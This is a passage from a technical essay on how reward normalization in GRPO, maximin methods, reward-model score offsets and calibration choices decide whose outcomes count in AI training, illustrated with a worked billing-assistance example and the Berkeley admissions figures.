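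With the division, B wins only if more than 14.0% of people are in hardship, compared with 9.1% when ranking by the average outcome. With equal weight per need, as with maximin, B wins if anyone is in hardship.

Equal weight per need lets whoever draws the strata decide which reply wins, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose a designer splits the routine cases by type of bill and success rates stay the same in each part. The two replies tie when there are ten routine strata and one hardship stratum, but A wins when there are eleven routine strata.

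### What the division does in GRPO

The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its rollout group. Suppose it trains an assistant that can't see people's needs and at first sends replies A and B equally often, with a large rollout group for each person. Without the division, the pull towards A would be $0.9 \times 0.04 = 0.036$ and the pull towards B would be $0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.040$, so training would move the assistant towards B. With the division, the pulls are 0.120 towards A and 0.082 towards B, as in the table, so training moves the assistant towards A until it sends only A.

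Researchers disagree about which prompts the division gives more weight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, support the complaint that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. They trace the complaint to the developers of Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. Wang and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that rewards with little variance, as on very easy or very hard prompts, produce weaker updates after normalization.

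On a hard prompt, where one attempt in eight is right, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 raises the right answer's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. On an even prompt, where four in eight are right, it raises a right answer's advantage from 0.5 to 1. The rare success therefore gets far more credit than a common one. But the average absolute advantage across all eight attempts is 0.66 on the hard prompt and 1 on the even one, so the hard prompt still has less influence in total.

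For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, Bay and Yearick's formulas give the general pattern, with $p$ as the success rate.

| Success rate | Weight on each point of improvement, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Size of the update, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Size without the division, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

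The second column shows the weight that training gives to an improvement, which is highest at the extremes and is what the "overweighted" claim describes. The third shows the prompt's actual effect on training, which is what the "suppressed" claim describes. This effect is lowest at the extremes because a small change in the model barely moves a success rate near 0 or 1. A prompt with a 5% success rate has 19% as much effect as one with a 50% success rate without the division and 44% as much with it, so the division only partly corrects the low influence of hard prompts.

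Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raises the share of training signal from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%, assuming very large groups. With eight attempts per prompt, many groups produce no training signal, and in a simulation the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The division still helped the hardest quarter of simulated prompts, which reached an average success rate of 99% with it and 88% without. But each simulated prompt had its own adjustable number, so the simulation could not show one prompt improving at another's expense, which is the conflict that matters when people with different needs share one model.

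The formula also gives the same extra weight to gains at both extremes. In the large-group limit, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$. Raising a success rate from 5% to 10%, or from 90% to 95%, then counts about 1.9 times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%, so the weighting doesn't specifically favor people whom the model serves badly. In Log 2, the routine cases are the ones near an extreme, so the division works against people in hardship.

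### When the size of a gap disappears

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also erase the difference between a reward gap of 0.04 and one of 0.40. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with two attempts per prompt, the better one always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. In that case, GRPO learns from pairwise comparisons, as DPO does.

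Larger groups keep more information, but not always the size of the gap. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers whose rewards are fixed and differ by $\Delta$, and the model gives the better one with probability $q$. The standard deviation is $\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the better answer's advantage is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\Delta}{\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

The gap cancels out in the first case but not in Log 2, where the same reply sometimes works and sometimes fails, and most of the standard deviation comes from that luck. A pipeline that scores replies with a reward model is closer to the first case, because the model gives the same reply the same score every time.

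RLHF instead multiplies the probability of each response under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. A wider gap in reward between two responses therefore produces a bigger shift in their relative probability. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO without the division by the standard deviation uses rewards in the same way as RLHF, but its penalty for leaving the reference model differs.

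Subtracting the group's average can also cause problems when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. Some designers add a bonus for variety so that the model doesn't give everyone the majority's answer. In a group of two attempts, both get the same bonus for differing from each other, so subtracting the average removes it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO keeps none of such a bonus with two attempts, a third of it with four and three-sevenths with eight.

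In a test on survey questions from many countries, the goal was to reproduce the spread of people's answers. GRPO with two attempts collapsed onto the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each response with what it adds to the group, lowered the error to 0.08. So even when a reward is designed to protect minority answers, training can produce a model that never gives them.

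### One standard deviation per cluster of people

P-GRPO, the method that Wang and colleagues tested on film viewers, moves the division from the single prompt to a whole cluster. A response with reward $R_i$ for someone in cluster $p$ gets the advantage

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_p}{\sigma_p} = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\hat{A}_i + \frac{\mu_G - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cluster's past rewards, $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are those of the current rollout group, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward doesn't change the average direction of training, so P-GRPO in effect maximizes average reward after dividing each cluster's rewards by $\sigma_p$. A given improvement therefore counts the same on every prompt within a cluster, but counts less in clusters where rewards vary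 more.

When choosing among four films, the model was right 65.77% of the time with P-GRPO and 63.79% with ordinary GRPO. In the paper's comparison with other methods, also for Qwen3-8B on the same data, the lead is nearly 4 points instead of 2, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A version with one cluster received lower rewards in training than one with ten, and the benefit shrank steadily as the researchers replaced more of the cluster labels with random ones.

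The model in those tests was given each viewer's profile. If a cluster's need is missing from the prompt, the division has the same effect as before. If the two needs in Log 2 are the clusters, their standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.49, and P-GRPO would favour A.

### A rule for comparing people's gains

Dividing by a standard deviation determines how much one person's improvement counts relative to another's. In Log 2, it makes a one-point improvement for someone with a routine need count 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone in hardship. Engineers usually present the division as a way to keep training stable, but moral philosophers and economists have argued about similar rules for decades.

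One argument for rescaling scores is that many have no common unit. If one group of raters uses the whole scale from 1 to 10 and another stays between 6 and 8, adding raw ratings gives the first group more influence for no good reason. Relative utilitarianism, which the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended, rescales each person's benefits so that the worst option counts as 0 and the best as 1, and adds them up. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord prefer to give everyone's benefits the same variance. They argue that this gives equal weight to each person, or to each moral theory that someone is unsure about. It also stops anyone from gaining influence by exaggerating.

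But their variance measures how much the value of the options differs for a person, while GRPO's standard deviation also includes the luck of individual outcomes. With only two options, both philosophical rules turn into a majority vote. In Log 2, the values of the two replies have a standard deviation of 0.02 for routine needs and 0.20 for hardship, and dividing the gaps of 0.04 and 0.40 by these gives 2 in both cases. B would then win only if more than half the population were in hardship, compared with 14.0% under the GRPO-style division and 9.1% under the plain average.

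The objection is that some people have more at stake. Suppose a designer decides that solving a hardship case is worth ten times as much as solving a routine one, because it keeps someone's electricity on, and multiplies the rewards for hardship cases by ten. The gap between the replies' rewards grows tenfold, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. The weight has an effect only if the designer applies it after dividing by the standard deviation.

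Equal weight seems right when the scores are opinions on arbitrary scales. It is much harder to defend for Log 2, where resolved cases are already a common unit and the gap reflects a big difference in what happens to people.

### Putting the worst-served group first

Maximin doesn't trade one group's gains against another's, but it requires knowing which group is worst off, and preference pairs don't show this. They fix each group's scores only up to an added constant. Suppose the hardship group's scores are 0 for A and 2 for B, and the routine group's are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The lowest score is 0 under A and 0.5 under B, so maximin picks B. If the hardship scores were 5 and 7 instead, they would fit the same preferences, but maximin would pick A.

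Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Among rules that combine the groups' scores separately for each response, only weighted sums, with or without an added constant, give the same answer for every set of scores that fits the preferences. They consider the plain average the natural choice because any other weights would count people unequally. Outcome logs don't have this problem, because a 20% success rate means the same thing in every stratum.

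MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies maximin to preference data. It trains one reward model per group, then trains the language model to raise the lowest group's expected reward. Because preference data don't fix the constants in each group's rewards, which group counts as lowest depends on how the reward models are built.

The method also depends heavily on the group with the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the method's tests on film reviews, in which the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. The model served the minority worse as its share of the population shrank, and the minority came close to parity only when it made up about 20% of the population. The error bound for a group's reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data from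 that group, so the bound is roughly ten times as large for a group with a hundredth of the data.

Log 2 would have the same weakness if it had only ten people in hardship, five for each reply. A would then tie with B or beat it by luck about one time in seven, even though B's true success rate is three times as high. A maximin pipeline would base its choice for everyone on those ten people.

Mukherjee and colleagues address this by letting the groups share most of the reward model. A common layer learns from everyone's data which traits of a response people care about, and each group needs only a few numbers to weight those traits. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF in tests on sentiment, mathematics and dialogue. It should help least when a group has a need that no other group shares, because the other groups' data then contain nothing to learn from about that need.

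Even with better estimates, maximin is open to the moral objection that it ignores what everyone else loses. Maximin would still choose B if B resolved only 61% of routine cases, although 24 fewer people in every hundred would get their problem solved.

### How much average benefit comparisons can recover

Even a designer who wants only the highest average benefit can't be sure of getting it from comparisons. Gölz and colleagues measure the worst-case loss with a ratio they call distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average that a method delivers. In their model, a person who gains $d$ more from one response than from another, on a scale from 0 to 1, picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. A higher $\beta$ means that people choose more reliably.

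The difficulty comes from the curve's shape. The share of wins minus the share of losses is $2\sigma(\beta d) - 1$. If this were a straight line in $d$, the average margin would be proportional to the average gain, and comparisons would reveal which response helps people most. But the line flattens as $d$ grows. For each unit of benefit, a slight preference moves the margin more than an overwhelming one, by a factor of up to

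$$\frac{\beta/2}{2\sigma(\beta)-1} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This factor is also the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison. It is 1.08 if people pick a perfect answer over a useless one 73% of the time, and 2.5, the earlier figure, if they do so 99.3% of the time. It keeps growing with $\beta$, as choices become more reliable and reveal less about how much people care.

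Nash learning from human feedback, which finds a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, achieves this limit. The worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad when $\beta$ is large, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ if the model also has to stay close to a reference model.

Real opinion data can produce a milder version of the problem. Shirali and colleagues used a survey of 5,101 Americans on how likely they were to consider an electric car to estimate how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each of the four answers. The Borda count, which standard preference training follows, ranked "not too likely" or its equivalent first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average score. Shirali and colleagues also show that a second comparison from the same person is enough for an approximate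 correction.

Knowing which groups people belong to helps more. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible guarantee to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. Its method, GLHF, lets the model respond differently to people in different groups. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, where 1 means no loss.

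In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning. The test simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and held out other ratings to measure the benefit directly. The guarantee applies only if someone has listed the group and the system can identify its members during both training and use, conditions that rare needs often fail. Smaller groups also require more data, so a group with 1% of users needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population would.

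These bounds describe the worst population a method could face, and distortion across Log 2 as a whole is much lower. Following the majority and sending everyone A resolves 84.8% of cases instead of 85.2%, a distortion of 1.005. But for the people in hardship, it resolves 20% instead of 60%, a distortion of 3.

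## Checking fairness inside strata and across them

A model can pick the better reply within every stratum and still disadvantage the people in one of them. The disadvantage appears only when scores from different strata are compared, so comparisons within strata can't reveal it. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or products a person sees, routinely rank items from different groups against each other. Researchers at Google built a test for this problem.

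### Accuracy within groups and between them

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, start from pairwise accuracy. This is the probability that an item the user clicked ranks above a relevant item the user didn't click, for the same request. They then sort items into groups, such as posts by one demographic group and all other posts. Intra-group accuracy uses only pairs from the same group, and inter-group accuracy uses only pairs with one item from each. For clicked items from group $s$, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

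$$\text{Acc}_s = w_s\,\text{Intra}_s + (1-w_s)\,\text{Inter}_s,$$

where $w_s$ is the share of pairs in which the unclicked item also comes from group $s$.

In one example, a system ranks three items from group A and three from group B. One user sees the order A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and clicks A1. Another sees A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and clicks B1. Each clicked item ranks above two of the other five, so overall accuracy is 40% in both cases. But A1 ranks below both other A items and above two of the three B items, while B1 ranks above both other B items and below every A item. The second list puts all of group B below all of group A, even though the user wanted something from B.

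The same thing can happen to replies about overdue bills. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| | Good replies | Bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine need | 9 and 8 | 7 and 6 |
| Hardship need | 4 and 3 | 2 and 1 |

Intra-group accuracy is 100% for both needs. Inter-group accuracy is 100% for good routine replies and 0% for good hardship replies, which score below even the bad routine ones. Overall accuracy is therefore 100% for routine needs and 50% for hardship. The usual check on a reward model compares replies to the same prompt, so it would show a perfect result.

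Beutel and colleagues found a milder version in a large production recommender. They showed users random pairs of items in random order and recorded the clicks. The sensitive subgroup they studied made up about 0.2% of all items. Accuracy for the other items was 14.9% higher within groups and 35.6% higher between groups. They then added a training penalty for predicting clicks better for one group than the other. The between-group gap fell to 2.6%, and overall engagement stayed about the same in most live tests. The within-group gap, which the penalty did not target, rose slightly to 16.7%.

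The test compares clicked items only with others that held users' attention equally well, which keeps clickbait from counting as a success but also hides any disadvantage that takes the form of weaker engagement. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) points out that most other fairness measures for rankings give more weight to the top of the list, where people look. Pairwise accuracy treats a swap between places 1 and 2 the same as a swap between places 99 and 100.

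### Scores without a common zero

Preference pairs drawn only inside strata allow scores like those in the table, because such pairs fix each prompt's scores only up to an added constant. Raising all four hardship scores by 5 would fit the training pairs equally well, so the pairs can't determine whether a response scored 4 for one need is worse than a response scored 7 for the other. Scores from a real reward model can also mean different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness data, and compared each score with the response's rank among the hundred. On most prompts the score and the rank disagreed, by an amount that varied with the prompt.

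The offset does no harm when the scores only help choose a reply to one prompt, because it cancels, as it also does in a group-relative advantage, which subtracts the prompt's average. It does harm when one threshold applies to everybody. If a pipeline keeps only replies that score above 5 as training data, it keeps all four routine replies, good and bad, and discards every reply to people in hardship. If a service sends replies above 5 automatically and passes the rest to a member of staff, bad routine replies go out unchecked, and people in hardship wait even when the assistant has already written a helpful reply.

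Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, measured this effect across 23 languages, using professional translations of the same prompts and responses. Reward models often picked the better response more than 90% of the time. But with a single threshold set at the median score, the share of responses that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Languages with less training data tended to get higher scores. For one loaded question about free speech, a reward model ranked the good answer above the bad one in both English and Ukrainian, but the bad answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A filter with one threshold for both languages blocked the bad answer in English and let it through in Ukrainian.

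A separate threshold for each language would remove the average difference, but the system would then have to recognize the language. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of these prompts as English. English had the lower threshold, so the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

Setting thresholds so that the same share of replies passes in every stratum also assumes that every stratum has the same share of good replies. That assumption holds for translations but wouldn't hold for Log 2, where Reply A resolves 92% of routine cases and 20% of hardship cases. Equal pass rates there would hide how badly the assistant serves people in hardship.

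This difficulty affects a test of eight reward models in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Song and colleagues took 2,000 scientific abstracts from each of eight fields and had the models score each one as the response to a prompt asking for an abstract to fit its title. All eight models gave significantly different average scores to different fields. Song and colleagues call this unfair because experts wrote all the abstracts, but titles may reveal more about a paper in some fields than in others, so the abstracts may not fit their prompts equally well. Their finding that the top-ranked models are fairer is weaker still, because they measure unfairness as the largest gap between fields divided by the model's average score. Adding 100 to every score would change that ratio without changing any preference.

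*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives ten reward models the same question in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, each paired with the same answer. Averaged over the models, the standard version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm questions and 0.14 lower on planning questions. These effects are small, but they have opposite signs, so averaging over all tasks would partly cancel them.

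Comparisons between strata could supply the missing information. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024), in *Fair Pairs*, warn that some ranking methods can overrate a member of a weak community who wins most comparisons inside it, and they measure errors over pairs within and between groups. When the replies are to different people, though, a cross-stratum pair has the confounding problem from Log 1, where most such pairs attributed a difference in money to the reply. It is safer to rank replies within strata and use outcomes to estimate separately how likely a given reply is to work for a given person.

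### The Berkeley admissions figures

Finding a gap between population groups doesn't settle whether the gap is unfair. The best-known example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973, when the university admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the figures by department and found no general pattern of departments favouring men. These are the numbers for the six largest departments:

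| Department | Men who applied | Admitted | Women who applied | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, which is a weaker form of Simpson's paradox. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. If both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, the departments would have admitted 39% of the men and 43% of the women at these rates.

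Conditional parity requires groups to have equal rates among people who share some accepted reason for a difference. Berkeley's admissions roughly met this requirement when department was the accepted reason, but women were at a large disadvantage when department was ignored. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is about whether department is a legitimate reason.

The case for conditional parity begins with the rule "treat like cases alike", which *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) traces to Aristotle's citation of Plato. A department can admit only people who apply to it. With the same applications, equal overall admission rates would have required some departments to favour women over men with similar records. Splitting the data by department also shows where a remedy could work. If the gap comes from where people apply, new instructions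 to admissions committees will do little to close it.

The objection to conditional parity is that the accepted reason may itself reflect disadvantage. Bickel and his colleagues argued that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. The university also influenced how many places each department offered, so it was partly responsible for the low admission rate in department F. US discrimination law has a related idea, disparate impact, which lets people challenge a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without having to show intent to discriminate. Conditional parity also gets easier to satisfy as the list of accepted reasons grows, and if every stratum holds only one person, there is no one to compare.

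Suppose a billing service solves 90% of problems that arrive through its app and 40% of those that arrive by letter, whatever the person's age. If 80% of younger people and 20% of older people use the app, and the rest send letters, the service helps 80% of the young and 50% of the old. Conditional parity holds exactly, but whether that excuses the gap depends on why the service solves so few of the problems sent by letter. If it put one employee on letters and twenty on the app, its own staffing caused the low success rate that it now uses to justify the gap.

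Some designers build this choice into a reward model. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) let a designer name a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and an unrestricted one, such as age. One version of their training method pushes the model to match human preferences equally well for every gender at a given age. In a test on US employment data, this reduced the gap from 0.062 to 0.042 without lowering accuracy, though the margins of error overlap. The designer still has to decide which attributes are unrestricted. The method's constraints use only differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model could satisfy them all and still have offsets like those Zhou and colleagues found between languages.

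### Calibration against equal error rates

Designers often want a model's predictions about people to be calibrated in every group, meaning that outcomes given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. They also want the model to make mistakes equally often in every group. Designers usually can't have both if the predicted outcome is more common in some groups than in others.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that someone writing about a bill is in hardship, and the service sends everyone who scores above 50% to an aid adviser. The model gives only two scores, 80% and 20%, and both are accurate in each of two regions.

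| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People scored 80% | 50, of whom 40 are in hardship | 10, of whom 8 are in hardship |
| People scored 20% | 50, of whom 10 are in hardship | 90, of whom 18 are in hardship |
| In hardship but not sent | 10 of 50 (20%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Not in hardship but sent | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |

A person in hardship is more than three times as likely to miss the adviser in the South, although every score is accurate.

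Better thresholds can't remove the conflict. Let $p$ be the share of a group in hardship, $m$ the share of those people whom the model misses, and $v$ the share of people sent to an adviser who really are in hardship. Those correctly sent make up $p(1-m)$ of the group, so those wrongly sent make up $p(1-m)(1-v)/v$. Dividing by the share not in hardship gives the rate of false alarms:

$$\text{false alarms} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m).$$

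If two groups have the same $v$ and the same $m$, both below 1, but different values of $p$, their false alarm rates must differ. Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation for yes-or-no predictions. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved the matching result for scores. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups, and people in hardship get the same average score in each group, as do people not in hardship. Then either the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect.

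To bring the South's miss rate down to 20%, the service would also have to send about 64 of the 90 low-scoring people, chosen at random. Then only 28% of the people it sends would be in hardship, and it would send 72% of those who aren't in hardship. That may be a good trade if being sent means one extra question about income, but probably not if it puts a mark on someone's credit file. The formula gives the trade-off between the two kinds of mistake, but someone has to decide how bad each kind is.

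*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defends calibration with the example of a forecaster who gives every day in one city an 80% chance of rain and every day in another a 20% chance. It rains at those rates in both cities. The mayor of the rainy city complains that her sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. But nobody could have told her sunny days from her rainy ones in advance, so the forecaster did nothing wrong. This defence is weaker for hardship, because the service can ask people about their income. If it never asked, the South's high miss rate is partly due to what the service chose to record.

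Predictions can also be calibrated when every member of a group gets the group's average. Beutel and colleagues use this to show that calibration doesn't guarantee fair rankings. A recommender that predicts the average click rate of its group for every item is calibrated for both groups, but it ranks every item from the more popular group above every item from the other. Calibration and fair ranking also conflicted in their live system. Before they added the training penalty, the system ranked subgroup items first about as often as users preferred them. Closing the accuracy gap required ranking those items first more often than users preferred them.

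### Fair on each attribute, unfair on the combination

Even after a team settles on a fairness measure, it can miss a badly served group if it checks only one attribute at a time. In this example, each cell shows the share of people whose problem the assistant resolved, and every cell covers the same number of people.

| | Renters | Homeowners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 90% | 50% | 70% |
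| Spanish speakers | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| All | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The assistant passes separate checks by language and by housing, but Spanish-speaking renters do 40 points worse than English-speaking ones. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side, although it can happen unintentionally. Their example is a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. Ekstrand and colleagues describe the legal version, which Kimberlé Crenshaw identified in 1989. Black women who had been refused promotions struggled to prove discrimination when their employer promoted both Black men and white women.

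Any imperfect model would fail a fairness check of every possible group, because it is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong, which nobody could have named beforehand. Kearns and colleagues therefore check every group that a fixed class of simple rules can describe, such as all combinations of recorded attributes. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes already give 262,144 full combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms can often find one in practice. Their method alternates between two programs, an auditor that looks for the group with the worst violation and a learner that adjusts the model to reduce it.

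The auditor measures a violation by multiplying the size of the gap by the group's share of the population, so a 50-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a 1-point gap for half the population. This weighting keeps the auditor from reacting to noise in tiny groups, but it is also a judgment about how much rare needs matter, even though the formula looks purely statistical.

Overlapping groups complicate training as well as checking, because a person may belong to several groups but gets only one reply. Brodkey and colleagues note that training separately for every pattern of membership in $K$ groups could require $2^K$ separate problems, each with a small share of the data. Their method, GLHF, avoids this. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding more combinations requires little extra data as long as none of them is very small.

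### Repairing one group at a time

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, applies calibration to a whole collection of groups that may overlap. Among the members of any listed group who get the same prediction, the average outcome has to be close to that prediction. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, write the condition for a predictor $f$ and a group $g$ as

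$$\sum_v \Pr[f = v \mid g]\,\bigl(v - \mathbb{E}[y \mid f = v,\, g]\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\mu(g)},$$

where $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0), $v$ runs over the predicted values, $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of the population, and $\alpha$ is a tolerance that the designer sets.

The basic repair algorithm that they describe works as follows:

1. Check every listed group. Stop if all of them meet the condition.
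2. For each group and each predicted value, multiply the share of people involved by the squared gap between the prediction and the actual average.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and replace the prediction there with the actual average.
4. Go back to the first step, because a repair to one group can disturb another that overlaps with it.

In Log 2, reply A resolved 424 of its 500 cases, so a model that predicts 84.8% for everyone is calibrated overall. Suppose the list contains the two needs, hardship and routine, and $\alpha$ is 0.001. The actual rate is 20% among hardship cases, which gives $0.1 \times 0.648^2 = 0.042$, and 92% among routine cases, which gives $0.9 \times 0.072^2 = 0.005$. Both values exceed $\alpha$, so the algorithm lowers the hardship prediction to 20%, then raises the routine one to 92%, and stops. Each repair reduces the average squared error by exactly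 the amount calculated in the second step, so the process must end, and multicalibration doesn't reduce accuracy the way equal error rates can.

The tolerance treats groups unequally, much as the auditor's formula does. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, a group that makes up half the population passes if its typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 4.5 percentage points, while a group that makes up 1% passes with an error of up to 32 points. A designer who cares about a rare need has to set a stricter limit for it and collect enough cases to check that limit.

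Multicalibration could solve the threshold problem for reward models, but the pipeline would need some outcomes on a common scale, such as whether a reply resolved the problem, as well as preference pairs. It could then convert each raw score into a probability of success that holds for every listed language or need. Fedorova and colleagues do something close to this to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. On computer-security questions, a predictor calibrated by topic gave one set of answers an average confidence of about 76%, and about 75% of them were right. But this average hid errors that cancelled out, because only 50% of the answers were right when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. Adding groups based on the reasoning cut squared error by 4.5% to 15% on four benchmarks, compared with calibrating by topic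 alone.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that their version of the technique is part of hundreds of production models at Meta. They attribute the slow uptake of earlier methods partly to the need to specify groups by hand, which practitioners often struggle to do.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward functions, without using named groups, so that the share of them preferring a response matches the share of annotators who do. If one annotator in ten prefers Reply B, reward functions with roughly a tenth of the total weight should prefer it too. This preserves a minority view that a single reward model would average away. However, the calibration only covers pairs of responses to the same prompt, so it does not make scores comparable across prompts.

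Every version of multicalibration depends on which groups its tests can describe. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues promise protection for any sufficiently large group that a chosen class of rules can pick out from the data, such as combinations of four attributes or small decision trees. The repair algorithm never corrects the prediction for a case that belongs to no listed group, however wrong that prediction is. If Log 2 had no field for need, and its other fields were all unrelated to need, a prediction of 84.8% for Reply A would pass every test but be wrong by 65 points for people in hardship.

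## What recommender systems learned from ranking within strata

Short-video apps learn what each viewer likes mostly from behaviour, because few viewers press a like button. The usual signal is watch time, which depends on the video's length as well as the viewer's interest. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) describes D2Q, a method that corrects for length at the Chinese app Kuaishou by ranking watch times only among videos of similar length. D2Q is a close precedent for automated preference construction because it turns a log of behaviour into labels that have meaning only within a stratum.

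### Ranking watch times among videos of similar length

Over 11 months, Kuaishou's recommender showed long videos more and more often. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. The system is optimized for watch time, long videos get more of it, and each new model then trains on a log with more long videos. Their chart shows only how the number of times videos of each length were shown changed, so it can't rule out that people also uploaded more long videos.

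They describe the problem with a causal diagram in which a video's length has two effects. It affects how long people watch, since a viewer who is equally interested in two videos tends to spend more time on the longer one. It also affects which videos people see, since the system favours long ones. Zhan and colleagues keep the first effect and try to remove the second. The procedure has four steps:

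1. Sort all views by the length of the video and cut them into strata with equal numbers of views.
2. Replace each watch time with its quantile, meaning the share of watch times in the stratum that are no longer than this one.
3. Train a single model to predict the quantile from what the log says about the viewer and the video, including the video's length.
4. For a new viewer and video, predict the quantile and look up how many seconds it corresponds to in that video's stratum.

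The app then ranks the candidate videos by predicted seconds.

The strata take effect during training. With squared error on seconds, predicting half the true watch time gives a loss of 900 for a 60-second view and about 20 for a 9-second view, so long views dominate what the model learns. Quantiles run from 0 to 1 in every stratum, so a quantile error of 0.1 gives the same loss for short and long videos.

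Zhan and colleagues tested the method on 1.35 billion views. The table gives the average share of a viewer's video pairs that each version ranked correctly by watch time.

| What the model predicts | Strata | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | none | 63.8% |
| Quantile | 1 | 65.6% |
| Quantile | 10 | 66.0% |
| Quantile | 20 | 66.8% |
| Quantile | 30 | 66.9% |
| Quantile | 50 | 66.4% |
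| Quantile | 100 | 66.4% |

More than half of the gain over predicting seconds came from predicting quantiles instead, before any splitting by video length. Splitting by length added as much as 1.3 points, though part of that came from an extra network component that makes better use of the video's length.

Accuracy fell beyond 30 strata, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating a watch-time distribution from a small stratum. That is a danger in most logs, but it probably doesn't explain the drop here, because even 100 strata leave about 12 million training views in each. If those views were independent, sampling error would shift a quantile by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Accuracy may instead have fallen because the shared model had trouble learning so many separate scales, though the paper doesn't test that.

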